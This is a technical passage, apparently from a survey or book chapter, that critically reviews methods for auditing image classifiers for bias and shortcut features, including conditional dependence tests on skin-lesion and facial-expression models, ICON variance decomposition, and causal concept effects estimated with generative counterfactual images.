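The null hypothesis is equalized odds, applied to the classifier's scores instead of its final labels. The test is therefore "oblivious" in Hardt and colleagues' sense, so it can't distinguish a classifier that uses gender from one that uses something else that differs between men and women in the same job.

Suppose the earlier classifier that fails on dark photographs gives doctors a score of 0.9 in bright photographs and 0.5 in dark ones. As before, 20% of the photographs of men and 60% of the photographs of women are dark, so the average score is 0.82 for male doctors and 0.66 for female doctors. With a few hundred photographs, the test would almost certainly reject independence, even though the classifier ignores gender.

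The causal graph rules out this case by assumption. It contains only the feature of interest and features independent of it, so it has no separate node for brightness, which is correlated with gender. The difference would disappear if an auditor also held brightness fixed, but auditors can only do this for correlates they have measured.

A coarse label causes the same problem. The label "melanoma" covers both thin and thick tumours. If older patients had thicker tumours and the network gave thicker tumours higher scores, the test would flag age, even though the network's response was medically sound.

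One of Reimers, Runge and Denzler's own results may have this weakness. They tested a network that recognises objects in COCO photographs and found that an object's vertical position affected the score for 51 of 80 classes, and its horizontal position for 10. The difference makes sense, since training included randomly mirrored images. But size affected the score for 73 classes, and objects near the bottom of a photograph are often closer to the camera and so look larger. Some of the apparent effect of vertical position may therefore be an effect of size.

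A network may use a feature even when the test fails to reject. In the same paper, a test of a network that distinguishes two species of sparrow found no evidence that it used the size or colour of the two markings birdwatchers use to tell the species apart. The test had only 120 photographs, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. More data would not always help, because the test can't detect effects that change individual predictions but leave their overall distribution the same. If a classifier relied on gender in opposite ways on hospital wards and in consulting rooms, as in the earlier example, male and female doctors could have the same distribution of scores, and the test would find nothing.

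With a yes-or-no label, an auditor can compare images that share the same label. With a continuous variable such as age, hardly any two people have exactly the same value. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that in this case, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate below a chosen level for every possible dataset can't detect any real dependence more often than that level. A useful test therefore requires an assumption about the data. Their test predicts X from the variables held fixed, separately predicts P from the same variables, and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It relies on both predictions being good, which an auditor can check more easily than most such assumptions.

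### Age, skin colour and coloured patches in skin-lesion classifiers

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) applied the method to skin lesion classifiers. They trained models from two successful designs and tested 23 outputs: nine for melanoma, six for seborrheic keratosis (a benign growth), and eight from an ensemble that distinguishes eight diagnoses.

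Because no single test of dependence is best for all data, the researchers used three. The first, partial correlation, subtracts each label's average from both variables and correlates what is left, so it detects only linear effects. The second checks whether decision trees can predict one variable from the other. The third, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), can detect many kinds of non-linear effects. The researchers counted a feature as used if at least two tests were significant.

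Four features with little or no medical meaning served as a check for false alarms. They included the angle of the lesion in the picture and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigned to its outline. Of 92 combinations of feature and output, only two were positive, and both involved the image's number in the ISIC archive. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so even these two results might reflect a real difference between sources.

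| Feature | Outputs that depend on it, given the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Area of coloured patches | 22 of 23 |
| Patient's age | 20 of 23 |
| Border of the lesion | 15 of 23 |
| Skin colour | 14 of 23 |
| Number of colours in the lesion | 6 of 23 |
| Patient's sex | 4 of 23 |

Dermatologists use the lesion's border and colours to recognise melanoma, but the classifiers' outputs depended on the patient's age more often than on either.

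These counts depend heavily on the majority rule. HSIC alone was positive for sex in 12 outputs, compared with 4 under the majority rule, while the decision-tree test alone was positive for age in only 4, compared with 20. For the number of distinct structures inside the lesion, which dermatologists also consider, partial correlation was positive 4 times and HSIC 20 times. The researchers suggest that many structures make a lesion harder to classify without favouring any particular diagnosis. That would be a real dependence, but not what most people mean by bias.

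The results for age and skin colour are hard to interpret. A photograph shows only signs of a patient's age, such as body hair, and the lesions themselves may change with age. The researchers estimated skin colour from a small square in the top left corner of each image, but the colour of that square also depends on the lighting.

The evidence on coloured patches seems stronger, because a patch is visible and has no medical meaning. But more than 9,000 of the 10,000 images in that test came from one study of moles in children, which was also the main source of the patches. Benign images with patches therefore differ from many of the other benign images in the patients' ages and in where the photographs were taken. The networks may well have used the patches, but one would have to add or remove patches to be sure.

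### Facial symmetry

In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) combined the test with an experiment of that kind. They studied 17 facial expression classifiers, which they suspected of relying on symmetry. They photographed 36 healthy people and 36 patients with facial palsy, nerve damage that limits movement on one side of the face, while each person imitated a happy expression. Classifiers trained on one common dataset recognised 97% of the healthy people's expressions and 58% of the patients'.

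For each network, the researchers tested whether the "happy" score depended on the presence of palsy and on the similarity between the two halves of the face. All the photographs had the same label, so the label could not explain any dependence. Of the 34 tests, 33 were significant.

But Büchner and colleagues had photographed the healthy people with one camera system and the patients with another. The presence of palsy therefore coincided exactly with the camera, and no statistical adjustment could have separated the two. The patients also included more women (28 of 36) than the healthy group did (19 of 36). Büchner and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't isolate symmetry from other differences.

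They then generated 200 artificial faces with a three-dimensional model, which let them change one face's symmetry while its identity, lighting and camera angle stayed the same. At symmetry s = 1, both sides of the face made the full expression. At s = 0, the left side did not move. For each face, they varied s over ten levels and the progress of the expression, t, over ninety, and averaged the slope of the network's output F with respect to symmetry:

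score = average over s and t of ∂F/∂s.

To test a score for significance, they shuffled the outputs across the levels of symmetry 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled score was further from zero than the real one.

The average score was positive for all 17 networks and all six expressions. The largest was 0.037, meaning each step towards symmetry raised the output for "surprise" by 3.7 percentage points, or about a third over the whole range. The smallest, 0.0002, was also statistically significant for nearly every artificial face, but it is too small to matter in practice.

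These results can't be due to the camera, but the experiment changed more than symmetry. A face with one side frozen is less symmetrical, but it also has only half a smile, so part of the fall in the "happy" output may be a correct response to a weaker expression. Comparing these faces with symmetrical ones that had a fainter smile would have separated the two explanations.

Results on artificial faces may also not apply to photographs. One network recognised every fully symmetrical artificial face as happy but did not recognise any of the faces in real photographs as happy, even those of healthy people. Its response to symmetry in the experiment is therefore weak evidence of how it treats real patients.

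### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

The conditional tests examine one feature at a time and give a yes-or-no answer. Rane and colleagues' method, Independent Canonical Concept (ICON) decomposition, estimates how much of a layer's variance belongs to each of many concepts. To use it, an auditor needs the layer's activations for a set of images and a label for every concept in every image.

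The first step is partial least squares, a standard technique for finding what two large sets of variables have in common. Let A be the matrix of activations, with one row per image, and C the matrix of concept labels, with the true class as an extra column. After scaling every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the method finds weights u and v, each of length 1, that maximise

Cov(Au, Cv).

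Au is a combined activation, with one number per image, and Cv is a combined concept. For the doctor-nurse classifier, the first combined concept might be mostly gender with some of the doctor label. The method subtracts what this pair explains from both matrices, then finds the next pair. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

The second step divides the variance of each combined activation among the original concepts. The method ranks the concepts by the size of their weights in v and adds them to a regression one at a time. Each concept receives the extra variance it explains, so if two concepts explain the same variance, the one with the larger weight gets all of it. Adding up the results for all pairs, as shares of the layer's total variance, gives

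(sum of the shares of all concepts and the true class) + (unexplained share) = 1.

Suppose gender alone explains 40% of a combined activation's variance, the doctor label alone explains 35%, and the two together explain 45%. Then 10 percentage points belong only to gender, 5 belong only to the label, and either could account for the other 30. Statisticians have several rules for dividing those 30 points.

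| Rule | Gender | Doctor label |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable alone (marginal R²) | 40% | 35% |
| Only what the other can't explain (partial R²) | 10% | 5% |
| Shared part split equally (Shapley) | 25% | 20% |
| ICON, if gender has the larger weight | 40% | 5% |
| ICON, if the label has the larger weight | 10% | 35% |

If this combined activation makes up half of the layer's variance and there are no others, ICON attributes 20% of the layer to gender and 2.5% to the label, and leaves 77.5% unexplained.

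The data don't determine which concept the shared part belongs to, so no rule for assigning it is the correct one. Rane and colleagues chose theirs to avoid false alarms about concepts that merely accompany an important one. But with their rule, a small change in the weights can reverse the ranking. In the example, gender's share of the combined activation would fall from 40% to 10%, though the network had hardly changed. A different sample of audit photographs could have the same effect. ICON's shares also have no sign, so unlike TCAV scores, they don't indicate whether "woman" raises or lowers the doctor score.

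### Tests with known answers

To compare ICON with other methods, Rane and colleagues trained 90 networks on simulated images whose causes they controlled. The simulation had 100 concepts, of which 15 affected the images. The other 85 could not affect the networks, but 60 of them were correlated with concepts that did. To find the true importance of each concept in a layer, they computed how much of the layer's variance came from setting the concept to different values. They scaled the true and estimated importances to add up to 1 and measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences, as in Kumar and Ahuja's SURF measure.

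| Layer | ICON's error | Best alternative's error |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON did best in the inner layers, mainly because it assigned little importance to concepts that were only correlated with a real cause. When that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes assigned to these concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON assigned them barely changed.

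With an error of 0.22, ICON still assigned more than a fifth of the importance to the wrong variables. These results are for 500 images. With about 5,000, partial R² did as well as ICON in the second-to-last layer. An auditor who cares only about the output can use ordinary multiple regression with no loss of accuracy. Rane and colleagues point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to probes and CAVs, whose scores were never meant to be shares of variance.

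The next experiment used real skin photographs from ISIC. The researchers pasted the circular edge of a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, in steps of ten percentage points, and trained a network on each version. They then audited all ten networks on the same images, with the lens in 10% of the melanomas. The lens's share of the output, measured among the named concepts and diagnoses, rose from about 0% to 43% as the networks relied on it more.

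In the network trained without the lens, ICON found the lens in the early layers, which is reasonable because it was visible in the audit images, but not in the later layers. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of the melanomas, the lens remained important up to the output. Linear probes and CAVs showed only slight and inconsistent differences between the two networks.

To test for false alarms, Rane and colleagues took the network trained without the lens and audited it on image sets where the lens was increasingly common among melanomas, until the correlation reached 0.94. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's rose to as much as 12%. They repeated the test with a timestamp that was absent from all the networks' training images but often appeared with the lens in the audit images. ICON's score again stayed below 1%. Pattern-based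 CAVs gave a score of about 9%, while the score from classifier-based CAVs jumped between 0.5% and 11% from one audit set to the next, consistent with the instability of CAVs described earlier.

These are good results, but the false-alarm test was easy for ICON. When the lens almost always accompanies melanoma, the lens and the diagnosis explain nearly the same variance, and ICON assigns all of it to whichever has the larger weight, which in a reasonably accurate network will often be the diagnosis. The rule could therefore miss a real shortcut as well as avoid a false alarm. The researchers tested whether ICON detects a real shortcut only on audit images where the correlation between lens and melanoma was 0.30, so its performance at 0.94 is unknown. An auditor who can choose the images should use a set in which the suspected attribute and the label are only weakly correlated.

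The test also assumes that a network can't rely on an object it never saw in training. Such a network can't have learned that the lens indicates melanoma, but a dark ring around a lesion might still change its output. The researchers pasted in the lenses themselves, so they could have compared the scores for each image with and without one.

### Binge drinking and age in brain scans

Rane and colleagues also used ICON in a case where they did not already know what the network relied on. They trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people in UK Biobank, a large health study. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using ICON, they found that sex explained more of the output than any other concept, and that drinking explained almost nothing once sex was accounted for. The network's accuracy was therefore not good evidence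 that heavy drinking leaves a visible trace in the brain. A linear probe gave high scores to sex, drinking and several health measures, so it did not show what the network had used.

The researchers then trained another network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so two thirds of the advantage over random guessing had disappeared. The remaining 3.3 points might reflect a weak effect of drinking. In the original sample, the correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. If both variables are evenly split, guessing "binge drinker" for one sex and "not" for the other is right (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5% of the time. The first network did no better than this, which also supports ICON's result.

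A second network estimated people's age from brain scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of its output to true age and less than 1% to all other concepts together. A linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex. The employment ranking is probably a false alarm, since retired people are older and any output that tracks age will also track retirement.

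Rane and colleagues checked eight concepts with two other methods. For six, they could assemble a test group in which the concept was uncorrelated with age. If the network had used a concept as a substitute for age, the network's error should have grown in that group, but no error changed by more than 0.07 years on average. They also ran Shah and Peters's test of dependence, holding age and the other seven concepts fixed. It was significant for the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of drinking, which were ICON's top three after age, but not for employment status, sex or household income, which only the probe had ranked highly.

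The agreement on the top three concepts is weaker evidence than it seems, because ICON's scores for its second to fifth concepts all round to 0.001. Both methods are also vulnerable to unmeasured correlates, so they could agree and both be wrong.

The 77% also needs careful interpretation. The output is a single number per person, and if true age has the largest weight, its share is the squared correlation between predicted and true age. That share will be large for any accurate network, whether or not it uses shortcuts. Much of the 22% that ICON couldn't explain may be the network's ordinary errors, though Rane and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the list of concepts was incomplete.

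### Unlabelled and non-linear concepts

ICON can't name a concept missing from the auditor's list. If the doctor-nurse classifier relied on bookshelves and nobody had labelled them, ICON would attribute their variance partly to correlated concepts such as "office" and leave the rest unexplained. Variance from a labelled concept that the network encoded non-linearly would also be left unexplained, and ICON doesn't distinguish the two cases.

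In the skin-lesion networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer that the researchers examined. At the output, it was about 55% for the network trained without the lens and 42% for the one trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas. The lens's 43% is a share of the explained variance only, so its share of the output's total variance was smaller. When most of a hidden layer's variance is unexplained, a low score for gender in that layer is weak evidence that the network ignores gender.

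Rane and colleagues recommend supplying ICON with every available concept and tracking each one across several layers. They also recommend checking any suspect concept with another method, because ICON works from observed correlations and they have not established when its shares can be interpreted as causal effects.

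## The causal effect of a concept on a classifier

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) define a concept's effect by intervention rather than by observed correlations. The effect is the average difference in a classifier's output between switching the concept on and switching it off, while keeping other concepts the same. To measure the effect of "male" on a doctor classifier, the ideal experiment would replace every male doctor in the photographs with a female doctor dressed and positioned in the same way.

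### Concepts, images and outputs

In Goyal and colleagues' causal model, concepts cause the image and the image causes the output. A person who intends to write a 7 makes certain strokes, and the strokes produce a picture of a 7. In the same way, the objects in a street, the light and the camera produce the pixels of a photograph. Some concepts also tend to occur together, as cars and bicycles do. For concepts that are either present (1) or absent (0), the model is

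(C₀, C₁, …, C_k) = h(ε_C)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε_I),

where h determines which concepts occur together, g turns them into an image I, and ε_C and ε_I are independent random terms. The classifier then computes f(I).

The intervention do(C₀ = 1) takes the concept values that h produces, sets C₀ to 1, and passes the result to g. This breaks the link between C₀ and the other concepts. For example, cars are more common than usual in street photographs that contain a bicycle, but adding a bicycle to every street photograph would not change the share with cars.

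The causal concept effect is the difference between two such interventions:

CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)],

where E_g is the average over images that g produces. Statisticians call the same quantity an average treatment effect. The subscript matters because a bicycle pasted onto a scene may affect the output differently from one that was really there. An auditor can run f on any image, so the difficulty of measuring CaCE lies almost entirely in g.

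Without the do-operator, the formula becomes an ordinary difference in conditional means:

E[f(I) | C₀ = 1] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0].

This compares images that happen to show the concept with images that don't, so anything that accompanies the concept also affects the result. The 30-point parity gap of the perfect doctor-nurse classifier is one such difference, but the classifier's CaCE for "man" would be zero if it used only clothing.

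The standard remedy for confounding is to compare images that share the same values s of the other relevant concepts, and then average over those values:

Σ_s P(s) × (E[f(I) | C₀ = 1, s] − E[f(I) | C₀ = 0, s]).

This works only if s includes every confounder. Goyal and colleagues argue that this is rarely possible for natural images, since nobody knows the full causal graph behind them. If s lists many concepts, most combinations of them would also have no photographs. Holding the image itself fixed would not work either, because the concept affects the output only through the image, so the difference would always be zero.

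### The coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues first used artificial images in which they controlled g completely. Each image contains one bar. The bar's orientation is the class, and its colour, red or green, is the concept. They could recolour a bar without changing its position or width, so they could compute the true CaCE. They trained a small network on each of several datasets with different correlations between colour and orientation.

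| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Conditional difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The conditional differences are close to what the correlation alone would produce. Suppose the test bars have the same proportions as the training bars and half of them are horizontal. With the 60–40 split, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal, so a network that looked only at orientation would have a conditional difference of 0.20, almost the same as the 0.21 in the table. With the 99–1 split, that network would have a difference of 0.98, and one that looked only at colour would have a difference of 1.00. The conditional difference barely distinguishes the two networks, even though the true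 effect of colour is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

Only part of the difference between the CaCE and TCAV results is evidence that TCAV is wrong. A neutral TCAV score is about 0.5, not 0, and the score ignores the size of the slopes. A score of 0.76 is therefore only 0.26 above neutral, and it could be correct even if recolouring a bar hardly changes the output. A score of 1.00 is also compatible with a true effect of 0.58.

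Another network provides better evidence against using TCAV to measure how much a classifier relies on a concept. In its training set, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, so the true effect of colour was zero. Its TCAV score was still 1.0, higher than the 0.96 of the network with a true effect of 0.47, and rescaling the scores can't correct that order.

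### Two estimates from a generative model

For real photographs, Goyal and colleagues approximate g with a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), trained on the same data as the classifier. The VAE's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and its decoder turns z back into an image. Both receive the class label and the concept label, so z should only need to describe everything else about the image.

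The decoder-only estimate involves no real images at the time of measurement. It draws a random z, keeps the class label l fixed, and decodes z twice, once with the concept and once without it. Averaging over n draws gives

(1/n) Σ [f(dec(zᵢ, 1, l)) − f(dec(zᵢ, 0, l))].

The encoder-decoder estimate infers z from a real image, decodes z with the concept label reversed, and compares the classifier's output for the generated image with its output for the original. The estimated effect is f(original) − f(generated) if the original shows the concept, and f(generated) − f(original) if it doesn't. This version can measure the effect for a chosen set of images, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

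Besides the bars, the researchers tested the estimates on pasted objects and blond hair. For the first of these, they pasted a cut-out object, always at the same size and position, into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these scenes because networks confuse them. When the scenes were easier to tell apart, networks learned not to use the object, so its true effect was zero despite its correlation with the scene.

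To measure the effect of blond hair, they trained classifiers to label CelebA faces as male or female, using subsets in which blond hair was more common among women. The true effect was unknown, so they estimated a reference value with StarGAN, another generative model, which can change hair colour realistically.

| Concept and its share in each class | True or reference effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Conditional difference |
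|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bar, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red bar, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.49 |
| Blond hair, 60% and 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.152 |
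| Blond hair, 99% and 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |
| Blond hair, 99% and 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 |

The decoder-only estimate was within about 0.06 of the truth in every test on bars and pasted objects. The encoder-decoder estimate was often only half the true effect. For one object, it was 0.345 when the true effect was 0.694. One possible reason is that this method compares a real image with a generated one. If blur makes the classifier less confident about generated images, the estimate will be too low, whereas the decoder-only method compares two images with similar blur. Another possible reason is that z may still contain information about the concept, so reversing the label doesn't fully change the image.

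On CelebA, the encoder-decoder estimate looks better, but its agreement with the reference is weaker evidence than agreement with a true effect would be. Goyal and colleagues also computed the reference by comparing real test images with generated versions, using StarGAN, which was trained on faces too. If both generators lightened the skin or added make-up along with blond hair, the two estimates could agree and both be wrong.

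Both estimates did well on coloured handwritten digits, where each digit had a typical colour and the researchers varied how far individual images departed from it. They measured the absolute change in each of the ten class probabilities and averaged over the classes. Since each set of probabilities adds up to 1, this average can't exceed 2/10, or 0.2. In the dataset with the strongest link between digit and colour, the true effect was 0.094. The decoder-only estimate was 0.097, the encoder-decoder estimate 0.099 and the conditional difference 0.154. A deep classifier relied on colour more than simpler ones did. Estimates from a VAE with convolutional layers, which are designed for images, were 8% to 49% closer to the true effect than those from a simpler VAE.

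### The diagnostic checks

An auditor normally doesn't know the true effect, so Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator. The first is to estimate the effect of the class label, which must affect the classifier's output. If changing a generated 3 into an 8 barely changes the output of an accurate digit classifier, the generator probably hasn't learned what the label looks like. The second is to estimate the effect of an irrelevant concept, such as a dummy mark added at random to half of the images. On the coloured digits, the average effect was 0.152 for the label, fairly close to the limit of 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy mark.

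Goyal and colleagues stress that failing a check suggests an estimate is badly wrong, but passing doesn't show that it is right. The dummy mark is a particularly easy test because it is independent of everything else in the images, so it can't show whether the generator adds a car whenever it adds a bicycle. A harder check would use a concept that is correlated with the class but that the classifier is known to ignore, like colour in the bars with the 60–40 split, where the decoder-only estimate was 0.02.

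### Changing one concept alone

CaCE assumes that one concept can be changed without changing the others. This fails if two concepts exclude each other, since a scene cannot become "night" and stay "day". *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) states a similar condition, called separability, for experiments with images. Separability requires that the feature of interest is not a function of the other features that affect the outcome, and that those features are not functions of it.

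An editing method may change several concepts together even when they could be changed separately. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes edits meant to change a CelebA classifier's decision about blond hair that altered gender and make-up as well as hair colour. An auditor would be wrong to attribute the whole change in the classifier's output to hair colour.

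Sometimes other concepts should change too, because the intervention causes them to. Jung and colleagues say that beards and hairlines, among other things, should change with a person's sex, and they consider a true counterfactual photograph impossible to obtain in practice. The choice of what to change affects the measured bias. For example, the doctor-nurse network in *Grad-CAM* had learned to rely on hairstyles, and an audit that changed everyone's gender but kept their hairstyles could miss this.

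Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, make these choices explicit by placing a causal model over the concepts. An intervention on one concept first changes the concepts it causes, and StarGAN then edits the image to match. Their measure for a single image is the probability of sufficiency, the probability that the intervention would change the output from y to y′:

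Σ_d P(d | do(C = c′), image) × [1 if the image edited to c′ and d has output y′, otherwise 0],

where d runs over the possible values of the concepts that C causes. Suppose that ageing a young doctor in a photograph would turn the person's hair grey with probability 0.6, and that the classifier changes its answer only for the grey-haired version. The probability of sufficiency is then 0.6. If the auditor had kept the hair colour fixed, it would have been 0. The two numbers answer different questions, because the first includes the effect of age through hair colour and the second leaves it out.

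The answer therefore depends on the causal graph. For classifiers of "young" and "attractive" faces in CelebA, Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to decide the direction of the arrows and required age and gender to be independent. They also assumed that no unmeasured cause links the concepts. As they acknowledge, no amount of data can confirm the exact mechanisms, so such a graph needs support from knowledge of the subject. When several sets of mechanisms are plausible, their framework can give a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

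### When the generator has learned the confounding

A generator trained on skewed data can reproduce the skew. If most of the women in its training photographs wear scrubs, it may add scrubs when it changes a man into a woman. The estimated effect of gender would then include the effect of clothing. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their artificial tests mostly avoided it because the concept was correlated with the class label, which the VAE received as an input and could hold fixed. A VAE for hospital photographs would not receive every relevant feature as an input.

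The same problem affects newer types of generator. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, created images of two digits on green or blue backgrounds, with a hidden variable that influenced both digit and background. A conditional VAE, a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model all reproduced the confounded relationship when generating a particular digit. A model designed for hidden confounding came closer to the right answer. However, retraining it from different random starting points gave nearly the same estimate, although the data were consistent with a much wider range of estimates.

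The data may not determine the answer. Suppose half of the images show a 1, and 90% of those have a blue background. An auditor wants to know what share would be blue if every image were made to show a 1. The images that already show a 1 contribute 45%. The data don't reveal what would happen to the other half, so the share could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Narrowing this range requires assumptions about the causes of digit and background, not more images of the same kind. Chen and colleagues therefore train several generators that fit the data about equally well but predict different results of the intervention, though they don't guarantee that these cover the whole range.

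*DoubleGen* (2025) describes the problem in CelebA, where some attributes are more common among people who are smiling. A generator trained only on smiling faces therefore produces those attributes more often than they would appear if everyone smiled. DoubleGen's correction assumes that the auditor has measured all the confounders.

A generator can also fail to produce an unusual combination of attributes, which hides an effect instead of exaggerating it. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, tried to add beards to women in CelebA, where bearded women are very rare. As measured by a separate classifier, their method succeeded for 1.3% of the images and an older method for 74.8%, though the older method produced visible artefacts. The researchers present their method's low success rate as faithfulness to the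 data. For an auditor it would be a serious fault, because a smile detector that relied heavily on beards would appear not to respond to them.

Edits can fail even when they don't call for an unusual combination. In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026), the image editor FlowEdit scored only 0.039 when asked to change baldness, where 1 means every edit succeeded. An auditor should therefore report how often the edits succeeded alongside their estimated effect. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) also points out that reconstructing the original image accurately doesn't guarantee that a diffusion model's counterfactual images are the right ones.

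### Average and individual effects

CaCE is an average, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. In the earlier example of a network that associates doctors with men on hospital wards and with women in consulting rooms, changing a man into a woman might lower the doctor score by 0.3 on the wards and raise it by 0.3 in the consulting rooms. If the two settings are equally common, CaCE is zero. CaCE therefore depends on the mix of images as well as on the network. If 80% of the photographs come from wards, the same network has a CaCE of 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.18.

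Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, define an individual effect alongside the average one. For an image x, the corresponding quantity would be

ICaCE(x) = f(x with C changed to c′ and the random terms kept fixed) − f(x).

In the ward example, the average absolute effect would be 0.3, which would show that gender matters, although not in which direction.

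Individual effects are harder to estimate reliably, because errors in generated images no longer cancel. Suppose gender has no effect, but flaws in the generated images raise the score by 0.1 half of the time and lower it by 0.1 the other half. The average effect is correctly estimated as 0, but the average absolute effect is wrongly estimated as 0.1. In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, a classifier was trained on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. Removing the glasses from a woman's face with the VAE reduced the probability of "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40. For another face and a classifier trained with a 60–40 split, the probability fell only from 0.94 to 0.92. The difference is consistent with the training data, but we can't tell from two faces how much of either change came from the glasses rather than from flaws in the generated images.

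### Removing objects

Some recent methods avoid training a generator for each concept. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, estimate the effect of removing things from an image. A multimodal language model lists what it sees, a segmentation model outlines each item, and an inpainting model erases the item and fills the gap. The score for concept k in image x is the fall in the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted:

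s(x, k) = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x without k).

The method then combines these scores across images, and a user can query which concepts matter most for a class. It needs no access to the network's internals and no predefined list of concepts. But it averages only over images that contain the concept, so its result can differ from CaCE, which also covers the effect of adding the concept to images that lack it.

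On ResNet-50, removing the most influential item in each image reduced the classifier's confidence by 94% on average, compared with 84% for CE-FAM, a method that uses the network's activations. These percentages provide little evidence about bias, because the most influential item may be the object that defines the class. Any rise in confidence also counts as zero in the average, so if removing an irrelevant item lowered confidence by 10% in half of the images and raised it by 10% in the rest, the result would be a 5% drop instead of zero.

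Russo and colleagues checked whether inpainting artefacts had caused the falls in confidence. They compared the original and edited images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ overall. The distances were small, 0.76 on one dataset and 1.20 on another. However, edits that leave most of each image untouched could give a small distance even if a classifier reacted to the filled-in patches. Erasing random regions of the same size would be a more direct control.

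Removal also works better for objects than for characteristics of people. For the class "volleyball", OCCAM listed "youth" among the most important concepts for SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. If the outline for "youth" covers a young player, erasing it removes the whole player, so the drop in score would be poor evidence that SigLIP relies on age.

### Changing the view in chest X-rays

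Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, adapted a pretrained generator to change a chosen variable in a chest X-ray. They used it to test whether classifiers that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, rely on the X-ray view. They trained classifiers on ten datasets in which effusion was increasingly concentrated in one view, then generated a version of each test image in the other view and recorded how often the prediction changed. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel in this rate, as they can in CaCE, but it misses changes in score that don't cross the decision threshold.

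The share of changed predictions rose from 11% in the least biased setting to 47% in the most biased. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary accuracy tests revealed little of the bias. The steady rise in changed predictions is good evidence that the method can rank classifiers by how much they rely on the view.

The size of the rate is harder to interpret. Xing and colleagues describe the 11% as the rate with no bias, but even in that dataset effusion occurred in 17.9% of the images from one view and 9.9% from the other, so some of the 11% may reflect real reliance on the view. Some may also come from the generator. In a separate test, classifiers used to check the edited images identified the original effusion status in only 73% of them after a change of view. These classifiers also make mistakes, but if the edits sometimes added or removed fluid, a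 changed prediction could be correct.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on images altered in ordinary ways, such as mirroring and small colour changes. This control can show whether the classifiers are sensitive to edits in general, but not whether they react to traces left by the generator. Passing each X-ray through the generator without changing the view would test for that reaction.

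The success rate of edits depends on the classifier used to measure it. Xing and colleagues used six independent classifiers to check whether the same set of edits had reversed the effusion status, and the success rate ranged from 32% to 47%. All six classifiers ranked the generators in nearly the same order, so comparisons between generators are more reliable than any single success rate.

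## Auditing with generated and edited images

An auditor can test whether long hair lowers the doctor score by generating two pictures of the same invented doctor that differ only in hair length and comparing their scores. The average difference over many such pairs approximates the causal concept effect. Most of the work is making sure that hair length is the only relevant difference.

### Attribute directions

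Denton and colleagues audited their smile detector in this way. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on CelebA. Its generator G turns a latent code z, a list of 128 random numbers, into a face, while a second network learns to tell generated faces from real ones. The competition makes the generated faces more realistic. A GAN has no built-in way to get from a face back to its code, so the researchers also trained an encoder E on generated faces to minimise

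‖z − E(G(z))‖².

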